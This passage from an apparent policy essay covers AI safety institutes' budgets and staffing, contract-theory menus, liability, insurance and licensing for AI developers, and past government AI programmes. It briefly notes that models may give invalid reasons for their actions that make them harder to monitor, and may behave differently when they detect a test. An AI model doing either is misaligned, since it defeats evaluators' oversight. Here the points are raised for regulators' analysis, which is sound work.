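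UK AISI has no such power but still gets a lot done. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which has stopped publishing its assessments. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. UK AISI's staff are also closer to ministers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has advised the prime minister on AI.

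### What CAISI's full task would cost

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI a long list of tasks, and IFP estimates that carrying out all of them would cost $84 million a year. It divides the work into four parts:

- bringing AI experts into government ($3.5 million);
- developing tests and standards ($24.6 million);
- monitoring AI and running the tests ($13.7 million);
- sharing the results and working with industry and other countries ($10.2 million).

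These add up to $52 million. The rest covers managers and support staff, overheads, outside contractors and computing. IFP based the estimate on conversations with evaluation organisations and on staffing at similar bodies. It also estimated that a limited version of CAISI, which would run basic tests but leave many secondary tasks undone, would cost $26 million.

The estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high. IFP assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which frees the engineers who build them for other work. But Zero Energy took five months to build, and two models beat it the first time UK AISI tested them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate,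 the length more than doubles in the time it takes to build a range like Zero Energy. IFP, however, calls its staffing figures conservative because researchers outside government can do much of the work.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up, partly because it includes a highly secure computing facility. Official plans are much smaller. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, about the cost of IFP's limited version. However, it prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. A House bill considered in committee in June 2026 would allow at most $20 million.

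These sums are small compared with what the industry spends. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 equals more than $100 million a day, and less than one day of that spending would fund CAISI's full task for a year. IFP calculates that CAISI would have $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does. This comparison exaggerates the need, since testing a model does not cost more in a larger country, but it does suggest that the United States could afford to spend more.

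### Hiring and keeping evaluators

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, has since also been acting director of CAISI. Capable researchers may hesitate to join a body whose leaders change so often, particularly as staff now also report informally to the White House.

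Pay is an obstacle to hiring and keeping staff. At UK AISI, everyone except senior leaders earns at most £145,000, or about $195,000. IFP uses almost the same figure for CAISI's technical staff, $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. The Star reports that many of UK AISI's employees turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars. Someone who turned down $2 million a year from a company for a $195,000 government salary would give up about 90% of the company's offer. Some people will do that because they believe in the work, but a government that relies on them has a small pool to choose from and may not keep them for long.

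IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including salary, benefits and office costs. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 28 people, with almost nothing left for computing or contractors.

Federal hiring rules make recruitment even harder. The usual process compares applicants with a written job description, which led the Pentagon to reject Jack Cable, the winner of its hacking contest. Agencies can use special powers to hire experts directly or pay them above the normal limit, and both IFP and the Federation of American Scientists want CAISI to do so. These powers would help, but CAISI still couldn't match a company's offer of shares.

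Some evaluations also require a security clearance, such as tests of whether a model can provide classified information about nuclear weapons. Clearances can take months, and the United States normally grants them only to citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. By contrast, an American, Xander Davies, leads UK AISI's red team.

Slow hiring does more damage when people leave quickly. Suppose an agency has 30 technical posts, each employee stays for two years, and it takes six months to hire and clear a replacement. Each post is empty for six months out of every 30, so on average six of the 30 posts are vacant. New hires also need time to learn how earlier tests went wrong, and their predecessors may have left much of that unrecorded.

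Hiring from the companies brings in this kind of knowledge but creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and has since gone public at many times that value, so selling cost him a lot of money. A government that requires staff to sell such shares will lose some good candidates, but evaluators who own shares in a company they test would be hard to trust.

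### Secondments, contractors and AI tools

An agency can borrow some of the expertise it can't hire. CAISI leads a group called TRAINS that includes people from more than ten federal agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A nuclear physicist at a government laboratory can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is right, and CAISI doesn't need to employ one full time. But seconded staff eventually return to their own agencies, which may want them back just when a new model arrives. IFP calls secondments piecemeal and says that secondments and paid work for other agencies together could not support even its limited version of CAISI.

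Contractors are useful for work that an agency can define in advance, as SpecterOps's part in Zero Energy shows. They may also be able to check the government's judgement. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. The government can then ask for up to 30 days of access to those models before their first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch mistakes in this process. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE assess the standards, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money.

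Extra review would probably improve the evaluations, but it would take time, and the government would still need people who understand the results. An agency without its own experts can't easily tell a careful contractor from a careless one, and it may not know which test to ask for.

AI tools can do some of the work. In a two-week exercise, UK AISI staff used frontier models to search a copy of the institute's research platform for security mistakes. They found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The institute has also released Transect, software that helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a long test. Tools like these could let a team of 30 review far more material.

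They can't decide which threats matter most or persuade a company to hand over an unreleased model. Evaluators also have to be careful when they use one model to judge another. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the invalid reasons models give for their actions could make them harder to monitor. A judge that accepts those reasons would miss the problem, and a judge from the same developer might be more likely to accept them. Staff therefore need to check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand, so the government still needs some of the experts it hoped to do without.

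## Writing rules when companies know more than the regulator

Even a well-staffed testing agency will know less about a model than the company that built it. The company knows how hard its engineers looked for faults and which faults they left unfixed. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how a regulator in this position can write rules that make companies act on what they know, or at least reveal some of it.

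### Hidden type and hidden effort

Economists distinguish a company's type (what it is like when the rules take effect) from its effort (what it does afterwards). A developer whose training method often goes wrong is a different type from one with a sound method, and either type may or may not work hard at safety. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) separates two branches of economics roughly along these lines. Mechanism design rewards people for reporting truthfully, while contract design rewards them for effort.

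The early work was about monopolies. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, considered a firm whose costs the regulator cannot see. The regulator asks the firm to report its costs and uses the report to set its price and subsidy. A low-cost firm is tempted to claim high costs, so the scheme has to leave it enough profit to make honesty worthwhile.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added effort in 1986. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the scientific background to Tirole's Nobel prize, describes a simple version in which a government buys something from a firm whose cost is

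cost = *β* − *e*.

Here *β* is how expensive the firm's technology is, and *e* is how much its managers' effort saves. The government sees only the final cost. If that cost is $90 million, the firm may have started at $100 million and saved $10 million, or started at $90 million and saved nothing.

If the government reimburses whatever a firm spends, the managers have no reason to save. If it pays a fixed price, they keep every dollar they save, but the price has to be high enough for even the highest-cost type of firm to accept. An efficient firm then makes a large profit, called an information rent, because the government cannot tell that it is efficient.

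Laffont and Tirole propose that the government offer firms a menu of contracts. A firm that expects low costs takes a fixed price, and one that expects high costs takes a contract under which the government shares any overrun. Each firm does best with the contract meant for it, so the government can infer from its choice whether it expects low or high costs. However, efficient firms still earn some rent, and the others make less effort to cut costs than would be ideal.

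The regulator has to know how types are spread across the industry to design the best menu, but a crude menu can do quite well. The Academy cites work by Rogerson showing that a menu of two contracts, a fixed price and full reimbursement, achieves at least three quarters of the best menu's gain if types are evenly spread and the cost of effort follows a simple curve.

### A menu for AI developers

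Suppose a government offers AI developers two options. They can go through heavy testing, which costs any company $20 million, or follow light rules and pay a $500 million penalty if their model causes a serious incident. Developers that choose testing do not face the penalty. A careful developer has a 1% chance of an incident and a careless one has a 10% chance, so under the light rules they expect to pay

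careful: 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million

careless: 0.10 × $500 million = $50 million.

The careful developer chooses the light rules and the careless one chooses the testing, even though the regulator didn't know which was which. A single rule would do worse, because testing everyone would cost the careful developer $20 million for little benefit, and light rules for everyone would leave the careless one untested.

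The penalty does not have to be exact, because any amount between $200 million and $2 billion separates the careless developer from the careful one. The careless developer prefers testing if the penalty is above the lower figure ($20 million ÷ 0.10), and the careful one prefers the light rules if it is below the higher figure ($20 million ÷ 0.01).

The light rules also give developers a reason to reduce risk. If the careless developer could cut its risk to 1% by spending $10 million on safeguards, the light rules would cost it $15 million in total, less than testing would. A developer that chooses testing has no such incentive, so the tests have to be good enough to catch the faults it leaves unfixed.

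If the penalty were above $2 billion, even careful developers would choose testing, and some might drop a useful product instead. The economist Roland Fryer says in *The Economics of Regulating AI* (2026) that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that were better than people at selecting on merit, because the legal risk was not worth it.

### Hidden incidents and unpaid penalties

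The menu stops working if officials miss too many incidents. If they detect only 30%, the careful developer's expected penalty falls to $1.5 million, and the careless developer's falls to

0.30 × 0.10 × $500 million = $15 million.

Both now choose the light rules. The 30% figure is only an illustration, but LawAI's criticisms of the Californian and European reporting rules suggest that officials could easily miss serious incidents.

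*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) shows that the hardest lie to deter is the one with the largest gain relative to its chance of detection, which may not be the most profitable one. The careless developer gains $20 million by avoiding the tests and has a 3% chance of paying the penalty, so the penalty must exceed $667 million ($20 million ÷ 0.03). But a higher penalty gives companies more reason to hide incidents. If officials then detected only 15% of incidents, the developer's chance of paying would fall to 1.5% and the penalty would have to exceed $1.33 billion. It may be better to spend money on finding incidents, because the original $500 million penalty would be enough if officials detected more than 40% of them.

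Audits can help too. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) models a regulator that audits a firm reporting high costs and orders a refund if its actual costs turn out lower. AI developers are tempted to claim that their risk is low, so a regulator could similarly audit some of those that chose the light rules.

A penalty also works only if the company can pay it. If the careless developer has only $100 million, that is the most it can lose, so even with perfect detection it expects to pay $10 million and chooses the light rules. A bigger penalty would make no difference. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem among young companies that sell automated legal help. These companies can serve thousands of users but may be unable to pay even a fraction of the damage from a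 systematic error.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. On Trout's mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, but many start-ups plausibly could not. Trout thought Anthropic might be an exception because it could probably raise more money. But a catastrophe could cost much more than $20 billion.

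### Liability and insurance as sources of information

Making companies liable for harm puts their private knowledge to use without requiring them to disclose it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) lists four factors in choosing between liability and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. A regulator's ignorance is a reason to prefer liability, while the chance that a company couldn't pay or wouldn't be sued is a reason to prefer rules. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell finds that using both is generally best. That seems right for AI, where regulators know too little and some developers could not pay for the harm they cause.

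Compulsory insurance could make some of the companies' knowledge visible in their premiums. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to look inside the company, and officials could treat an unusually high premium as a warning even if they never saw the evidence behind it. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants a requirement limited to catastrophic risks, ideally met through a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar scheme and suggests combining it with strict liability, under which a company pays for certain catastrophic harms whether or not it was at fault. Developers in a mutual would have a reason to watch one another because they would help pay for one another's disasters, and they understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer does.

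Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged policyholders to hide information. AI catastrophes would be especially hard to price because insurers have little history to go on. Ordinary policies don't currently help much because they almost always exclude acts resembling war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

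### Developers that misjudge their own risk

A developer's choice from a menu shows only what the developer believes about its own risk. If the careless developer thinks its risk is 2%, it expects to pay $10 million and chooses the light rules in good faith. Perfect detection and unlimited funds would not correct this mistake.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this problem. In the model, developers are more optimistic than society about the harm AI does to outsiders, and the regulator cannot see how optimistic each one is. Charging developers for the actual harm would work perfectly if everyone agreed about the risk, but not when they disagree. Suppose an AI system would earn $100 million, the regulator expects it to do $150 million of harm, and the developer expects $50 million. The developer will release it, expecting a $50 million profit after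 paying for the damage.

The regulator could stop this release by charging in advance, using its own estimate. But in the model, the regulator also wants the developer to test the product on the right number of people first, which requires the charge to vary with the developer's optimism. Developers would then pretend to be pessimistic so they could pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose two stages. The regulator first allows a full release or restricts the product to a limited number of users. It then uses the results to approve wider release or order the company to withdraw the product. In their model, this gives the best possible outcome without the regulator having to learn what the developer believes. The trial produces facts that neither side had before, whereas a menu is meant to catch liars. Some companies already run such trials voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its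 restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026.

The result depends heavily on whose beliefs are used to judge success. Guerreiro and colleagues use society's beliefs, which their regulator shares. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the procedure will hold back good products. The procedure also requires a company to be able to withdraw its product, which is impossible once people have downloaded an open-weight model. For such models, the regulator has to allow or forbid the release based on its first estimate. A limited trial, like any test, can also miss rare faults.

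### Charges or limits

A regulator can put a price on risk or limit it directly. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when each is better. For AI, let *q* be the amount of risk reduction, for example the number of serious cyberattacks that a company's safeguards prevent. *B*(*q*) is the benefit to society and *C*(*q*) is the cost to the company. A regulator who knew both could find the best *q* and get the same result by ordering it or by setting the right charge. The methods differ when the regulator is unsure about the costs:

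advantage of a charge = *σ*²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²).

- *σ*² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of risk reduction.
- *B*″ is how fast the marginal benefit changes as *q* rises. It is negative, because each extra unit is worth less than the one before.
- *C*″ is how fast the marginal cost rises with *q*. It is positive.

A positive answer favours a charge and a negative one favours a limit. With *σ*² = 4 and *C*″ = 2, the advantage of a charge is

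4 × (−1 + 2) / 8 = +0.5 if *B*″ = −1

4 × (−6 + 2) / 8 = −2 if *B*″ = −6.

To see why, suppose each unit of risk reduction costs 2 more than the regulator expected. Under a limit, the company still has to meet the target, while under a charge it stops one unit short. Skipping that unit saves 1, the average amount by which its cost exceeded the benefit the regulator expected from it. But protection becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer, so skipping the unit also loses a further 0.5 in the first calculation and 3 in the second.

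When harm rises steeply, a limit is safer than a charge. A country's hospitals might cope with ten cyberattacks a month but not with fifty, and a developer that finds safeguards expensive should not be free to pay the charge and carry on. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. A government that only offered a price per flight might get too few. Charges are also risky when marginal cost is nearly flat, because a small mistake in the charge then greatly changes the company's behaviour. Weitzman thought charges could go disastrously wrong far more often than limits.

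The size of the harm does not by itself determine whether the formula favours a charge. If *q* measured the percentage-point reduction in the chance of a single disaster of fixed size, every point would be worth the same, so *B*″ would be zero. The formula would then favour a charge however terrible the disaster, though the company would still have to be able to pay it.

A regulator has to know which slope is steeper to choose between the two methods, and how wrong it tends to be about costs to judge how much the choice matters. It then has to set the charge or the limit, and Weitzman points out that both require the same information. A charge therefore does not free officials from the problem of dispersed knowledge. Nobody has measured either slope for frontier AI, and the formula is only an approximation for fairly small errors.

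Uncertainty about benefits affects the choice between a charge and a limit only if it is linked to uncertainty about costs, as it may well be for AI. If the models that are hardest to make safe are also the most dangerous, a charge will lead companies to do the least safety work on the models that need it most, which is another reason for a limit.

The case for a charge is stronger when there are several companies, because a charge leads those with lower costs to do more of the work. In Weitzman's version for several producers, the −2 above becomes +0.4 for five producers whose costs are unrelated, but stays at −2 if their costs always move together. Frontier developers use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably move together to a large extent. The rule can also guide governments that regulate separately. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds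 that each government should still compare its own two slopes, provided the uncertainties in different places are independent.

### Licences that bad providers would refuse

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a menu to AI. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which sets how much it can earn based on its system's test results. Ideally, compliant providers expect to earn more than the fee, while non-compliant ones expect to earn less and so choose not to enter.

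With an ordinary pass-or-fail test, a provider with a bad system will enter if

chance of passing × value of the market > fee.

A $15 million fee works in a $250 million market only if the test passes fewer than 6% of bad systems. In a $10 billion market, the same fee works only if the test passes fewer than 0.15%. A test that passed 5% would need a $500 million fee, which would also shut out many honest companies.

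Singh and colleagues' main result is that, apart from a technical condition, a suitable menu exists only if every random mixture of systems that break the rules also breaks the rules. Suppose a system has to be more than 60% accurate for each of two groups of people. One model scores 90% for the first group and 40% for the second, and another scores 40% and 90%. Both fail, but a provider that picks one of them at random for each question will score 65% for both groups and pass. Singh and colleagues regard this as evasion because neither model has improved, though people in both groups would get the right answer 65% of the time.

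Checklists usually have this weakness, since a system breaks the rules by failing any one item. This matters for frontier AI because a regulator may want separate requirements on hacking, weapons and loss of control. The regulator could treat every such mixture as a failure, but would then reject some honest providers whose results look the same. It could also replace the checklist with a weighted average, but then a good result on one item might hide a bad one on another.

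Singh and colleagues tested their scheme on an image classifier that distinguishes landbirds from waterbirds. In the training pictures, most waterbirds appeared against water. A model trained to rely less on the background earned the maximum licence, while one that often relied on it could not recover its fee. The test shows that the method can separate two small models with a known difference. Frontier models would be harder, because the method assumes that test results are a fair sample of a system's behaviour, and a model that detects a test may behave differently. The method also assumes that providers are rational, but an overconfident developer might pay the fee and enter anyway.

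### Regulators that change the terms

In the simplest versions of these models, the government sets its terms once and keeps to them. In practice, it may use what it learns to demand more. If a developer finds a way to do the $20 million of testing for $10 million, officials may double the amount of testing next year, and a developer that expects this has less reason to look for savings. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Tirole studied the same problem in government purchasing, where firms may avoid investments that would cut their costs. A law that fixed the terms for several years would help, but it would stop officials from responding to new dangers, and a new government could repeal it.

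Many menus also rely on payments that a regulator may have no power to make or collect. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) studies Baron and Myerson's problem without such payments and finds that a simple price cap can be the best policy. The nearest equivalent for AI would be one limit for every developer, which would reveal much less about them than a menu would. The models usually assume that the regulator wants what is best for the public, but a captured regulator could write a menu to suit the company it favours.

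Finally, the basic models treat a company's type as fixed, but AI systems keep changing. A developer that has a 1% risk when it chooses the light rules in January may have a 10% risk by June. The government could require the developer to choose again after every major change, but the developer would largely decide which changes counted, as with California's reporting rules.

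## Funding, buying and owning AI development

Regulators have to respond to whatever AI companies decide to build, but a government can also try to change that decision by spending money. It can pay for research, promise to buy a product, lend out computing power, subsidise an industry or own the developer outright. All of these require officials to judge what is worth building, the task Hayek thought governments did worst, but some require far more judgement than others.

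### How markets choose a direction

Economists who study directed technical change ask why inventors work on one thing rather than another. Market size and prices are two of the main influences. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, give the example of air conditioners. Innovation made them cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable, and more energy-efficient after oil prices rose. Manufacturers changed direction because energy had become expensive, and officials did not have to specify the new designs.

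Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, argues that markets can also misdirect innovation. He thinks companies and scientists are better placed than governments to experiment, but that some technologies earn more than they are worth to society. This can happen because sellers do not pay for harm to others, such as pollution, or because some products have much higher profit margins. In 2011 the melanoma drug Yervoy went on sale at $120,000 for a treatment that extended life by about four months, and margins like that draw research towards late-stage cures and away from prevention. Fashion also affects what researchers work on. Acemoglu suspects that AI researchers admire machines that match human abilities, and so work too much on replacing workers and too little on helping them.

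He concentrates on outside harm and profit margins because economists can measure them. A government that knows how much damage coal does can tax coal and leave inventors to find alternatives. It is much harder to tell whether a neglected line of research would succeed, or whether a popular one is a fad.

AI policies differ in the same way. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes Acemoglu's proposals, which include taxing labour and capital equally and publicly funding research on AI that helps workers. Officials could equalise the taxes knowing very little about AI. But to award the research money, they would have to predict how employers will use a product, and the same coding assistant may help a programmer in one company and replace one in another.

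### Temporary and permanent subsidies

Inventors build on earlier inventions, so a field that is ahead tends to stay ahead. In the simplest version of Acemoglu's model, the number of new ideas in a field is

*N* = *η* × *S*^(1/(1 − *δ*)),

where *S* is the number of scientists in the field, *η* is how easy the field is, and *δ* is how much scientists gain from one another's work. If *δ* is 0, a scientist is equally productive in a small field and a large one. If *δ* is 0.5, the formula becomes *N* = *η* × *S*², and each scientist's output rises in proportion to the number of colleagues.

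Suppose *δ* is 0.5, and 80 scientists work in field A and 20 in field B. Suppose also that the fields are equally easy and their ideas equally valuable. A scientist in A then produces four times as many ideas as one in B. To draw people into B, a government would have to make an idea there worth more than four times as much to its inventor as an idea in A. Once more than half the scientists worked in B, it would be the more productive field and the subsidy could end. If the government waited until the split was 90 to 10, it would have to make an idea in B worth more than nine times as much.

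Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a fuller model of clean and dirty energy. In their model, a temporary policy can be enough, and the best one combines a carbon tax with research subsidies, but delay makes the transition longer. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) gives some evidence for both parts of the argument, using car companies' patents across 80 countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, innovated more in clean technology, and companies with a history in one kind of engine tended to stick with it.

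The policy can be temporary only if the two technologies are close substitutes. If they are weaker substitutes, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the government has to intervene permanently. A safe AI model that did everything a dangerous one does would be a close substitute, as a clean power station is for a dirty one, and a temporary subsidy might establish it. Much safety work produces no such substitute. Software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, for example, does not replace a chatbot that can answer detailed biology questions. Developers will keep improving the chatbot, so somebody will have to keep paying for better screening.

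### Protective technologies first

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose that governments and other funders change the order in which technologies arrive by delaying those that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development* develops the idea and describes the technologies that reduce risk. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, such as locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Defensive technologies limit the damage without changing the dangerous technology, and substitutes do the same job as it does with less risk.

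Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. A powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use today, so cryptographers are developing replacements before anyone has built one. They know what the threat is, and the new encryption protects against it directly. Sandberg thinks the approach also works well in neglected fields, where a little money can buy a lot of progress. He thinks it is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict and often mix good and bad.

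AI is a general-purpose technology, and governments have misjudged much narrower ones. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of it in designing the stealth bomber. Some AI research is also hard to classify as protective or dangerous. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes the model safer in some ways but also a better product, so a grant for safety research may speed up development of the models that worried the funder.

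Defence may also be much harder than attack. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. That is a good reason to slow the dangerous work as well. Sandbrink and colleagues allow for this, since they present their approach as one way of generating policies, not as a replacement for broader governance.

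One advantage of funding protection is that only one funder has to get it right. If each of five independent funders has a 30% chance of recognising a valuable defensive project, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

### Grants, purchases and public computers

Research grants have the most influence over academics, who follow funding readily, and "perhaps too readily", as Sandberg says. Grants can support work that no customer would pay for, such as a study of how a model fails. They have less influence over a company that has more money than it can usefully spend on researchers.

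Purchases give a company a reason to turn research into a product. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings would bring it down to about 11% of its starting level. A government that buys panels while they are expensive therefore makes them cheaper for later buyers. AI purchases would work differently because software costs almost nothing to copy. A government could refuse to buy models without certain safeguards, and developers might then include those safeguards in every model to avoid maintaining two versions. *From Firms to Computation* mentions that governments could favour bids for AI that would help workers, but officials would again have to predict how people would use it.

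Public computing helps researchers who cannot afford to study large models. If an hour on an advanced chip costs $2, running 10,000 chips for a year costs

10,000 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $175 million.

Most rich countries could afford 10,000 chips, which may be enough to train a frontier model. The officials who allocated time on the chips would influence what researchers studied without having to design the research.

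An industry-wide subsidy requires even less judgement. A government that pays part of the cost of every chip factory doesn't have to know which design will succeed, but it also has little say over what the chips are used for.

### Two attempts to build thinking machines

Two governments tried to direct AI research in the 1980s, when the field was much smaller. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer project. The ministry wanted computers that would work out what their users wanted and do it. The project was based on logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, and on machines that could draw many conclusions at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

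Japan's Fifth Generation project was ending without having met many of its goals, according to a June 1992 New York Times report that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Japan's computer companies did not want the technology, and the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The plan had looked sensible in 1982, but the ministry kept to it while the industry went another way. The main benefit was the training of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

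Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the project was basic research for the benefit of the world and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. If so, giving the software away was not a sign of failure. But the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said in 1992 that it had failed to achieve its "grand goals". The choice of method looks poor even for basic research, since today's leading models learn from huge amounts of data instead of reasoning from rules that programmers write.

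Alarm about the Japanese project helped win money for an American one, the Strategic Computing Initiative. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, calculate that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, spent $1,000,417,775.68 on it between 1983 and 1993. DARPA pictured the programme as a pyramid in which better chips would make faster computers possible, the computers would run AI software, and the software would let machines see, hear, speak and think. DARPA also promised the armed forces specific products, including a driverless vehicle for the army and an assistant for pilots.

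The computers became much faster, but the AI software did not keep up. Managers tried at least eight ways of organising the programme. By 1991 Stephen Squires, who led its work on computer design, had given up on machine intelligence and was working towards a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. Like the Prussian foresters' rows of spruce, this goal was attractive because anyone could measure it.

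The programme also favoured particular suppliers. Two of them, Thinking Machines and Intel, came to hold about two thirds of the commercial market for massively parallel computers, which divide a task among many processors. In May 1993 congressional auditors criticised DARPA for overemphasising hardware and found that it had made no major purchases of new machines from the two companies' rivals. Squires lost his job that August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later. In *Computer technology* (2003), a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic notes that 90% of Thinking Machines' parallel computers had gone to federal agencies or defence contractors. DARPA had created customers for the company without showing that anyone else wanted its products.

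Alic still thinks calling the programme a failure would be misleading, because research can take decades to produce useful results. He has a point, since Squires helped convince doubters that massively parallel computing had a future, and developers now train frontier models on thousands of chips working in parallel. But those chips mostly descend from graphics cards for video games, so DARPA had backed the wrong product, even though the idea was good. *ARPA and SCI*, another review, suggests that many of the goals were premature. Meanwhile, as Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web with almost no funding.

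### When industrial policy has worked

Two programmes are too few to show how often governments choose badly, and both were unusually ambitious. Acemoglu summarises broader evidence on industrial policy (government support for chosen industries). The most convincing successes he cites came from support for whole sectors, such as heavy industry and chemicals in South Korea. But one study found that recent Chinese industrial policy had not made companies more productive, and another found that top-down incentives for Chinese academics had distorted what they studied.

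The evidence closest to AI research comes from US defence contracts. Traditional contracts became less effective over time, while those that gave open-ended support to new areas led to more successful innovations. DARPA did something similar with a prize, choosing the goal but leaving the method to the teams. In 2004 it offered money to any team whose driverless vehicle could cross a desert course. None finished that year, but five did the next.

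South Korea's experience is a better guide for countries catching up in AI than for the leaders. Its officials were building industries that already existed elsewhere, so they knew what a working steel mill looked like. Nobody has a finished example of the AI systems that frontier developers hope to build. Productivity is also only one measure of success. A Chinese policy that produced inefficient chip companies might still succeed if the government mainly wanted to stop depending on foreign chips.

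### Public money and private spending

Governments now spend far more on AI than they did in the 1980s, but companies' spending has grown faster. In January 2025 Chinese state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. The next month the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing. Governments can turn subsidies into ownership, as the US did in August 2025 when it converted about $9 billion of support for Intel into a 10% stake in the company.

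Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in one quarter of 2026, more than China's fund has to invest over several years. At that rate, the European fund would last six or seven months, and the entire Strategic Computing Initiative budget would last about ten days, or less than a month after adjusting for inflation. Governments therefore can't redirect the industry just by outspending it. Their money will have more effect on work that companies neglect, such as public testing.

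Governments may not want to spend public money on making AI safer. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, argues that states invest more in their own AI when their leaders see a sharper rivalry with other countries, but still rely on the companies that control the infrastructure. Wang compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. All four had expanded their capacity in response to AI, so the comparison cannot show what governments do without such rivalry. But if Wang is right, much public money will go to competing with other countries and relatively little to making AI safer.

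### A single public project

A government could go further and take charge of frontier development itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is wise. She notes that the government might not need to nationalise any company, because it could perhaps use the Defense Production Act to reserve the computing power its project needs, though lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this.

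In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow gradually and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Members would gain access to advanced chips. Belfield expected training runs to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, although investors have so far kept paying for them. He accepts that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for huge data centres.

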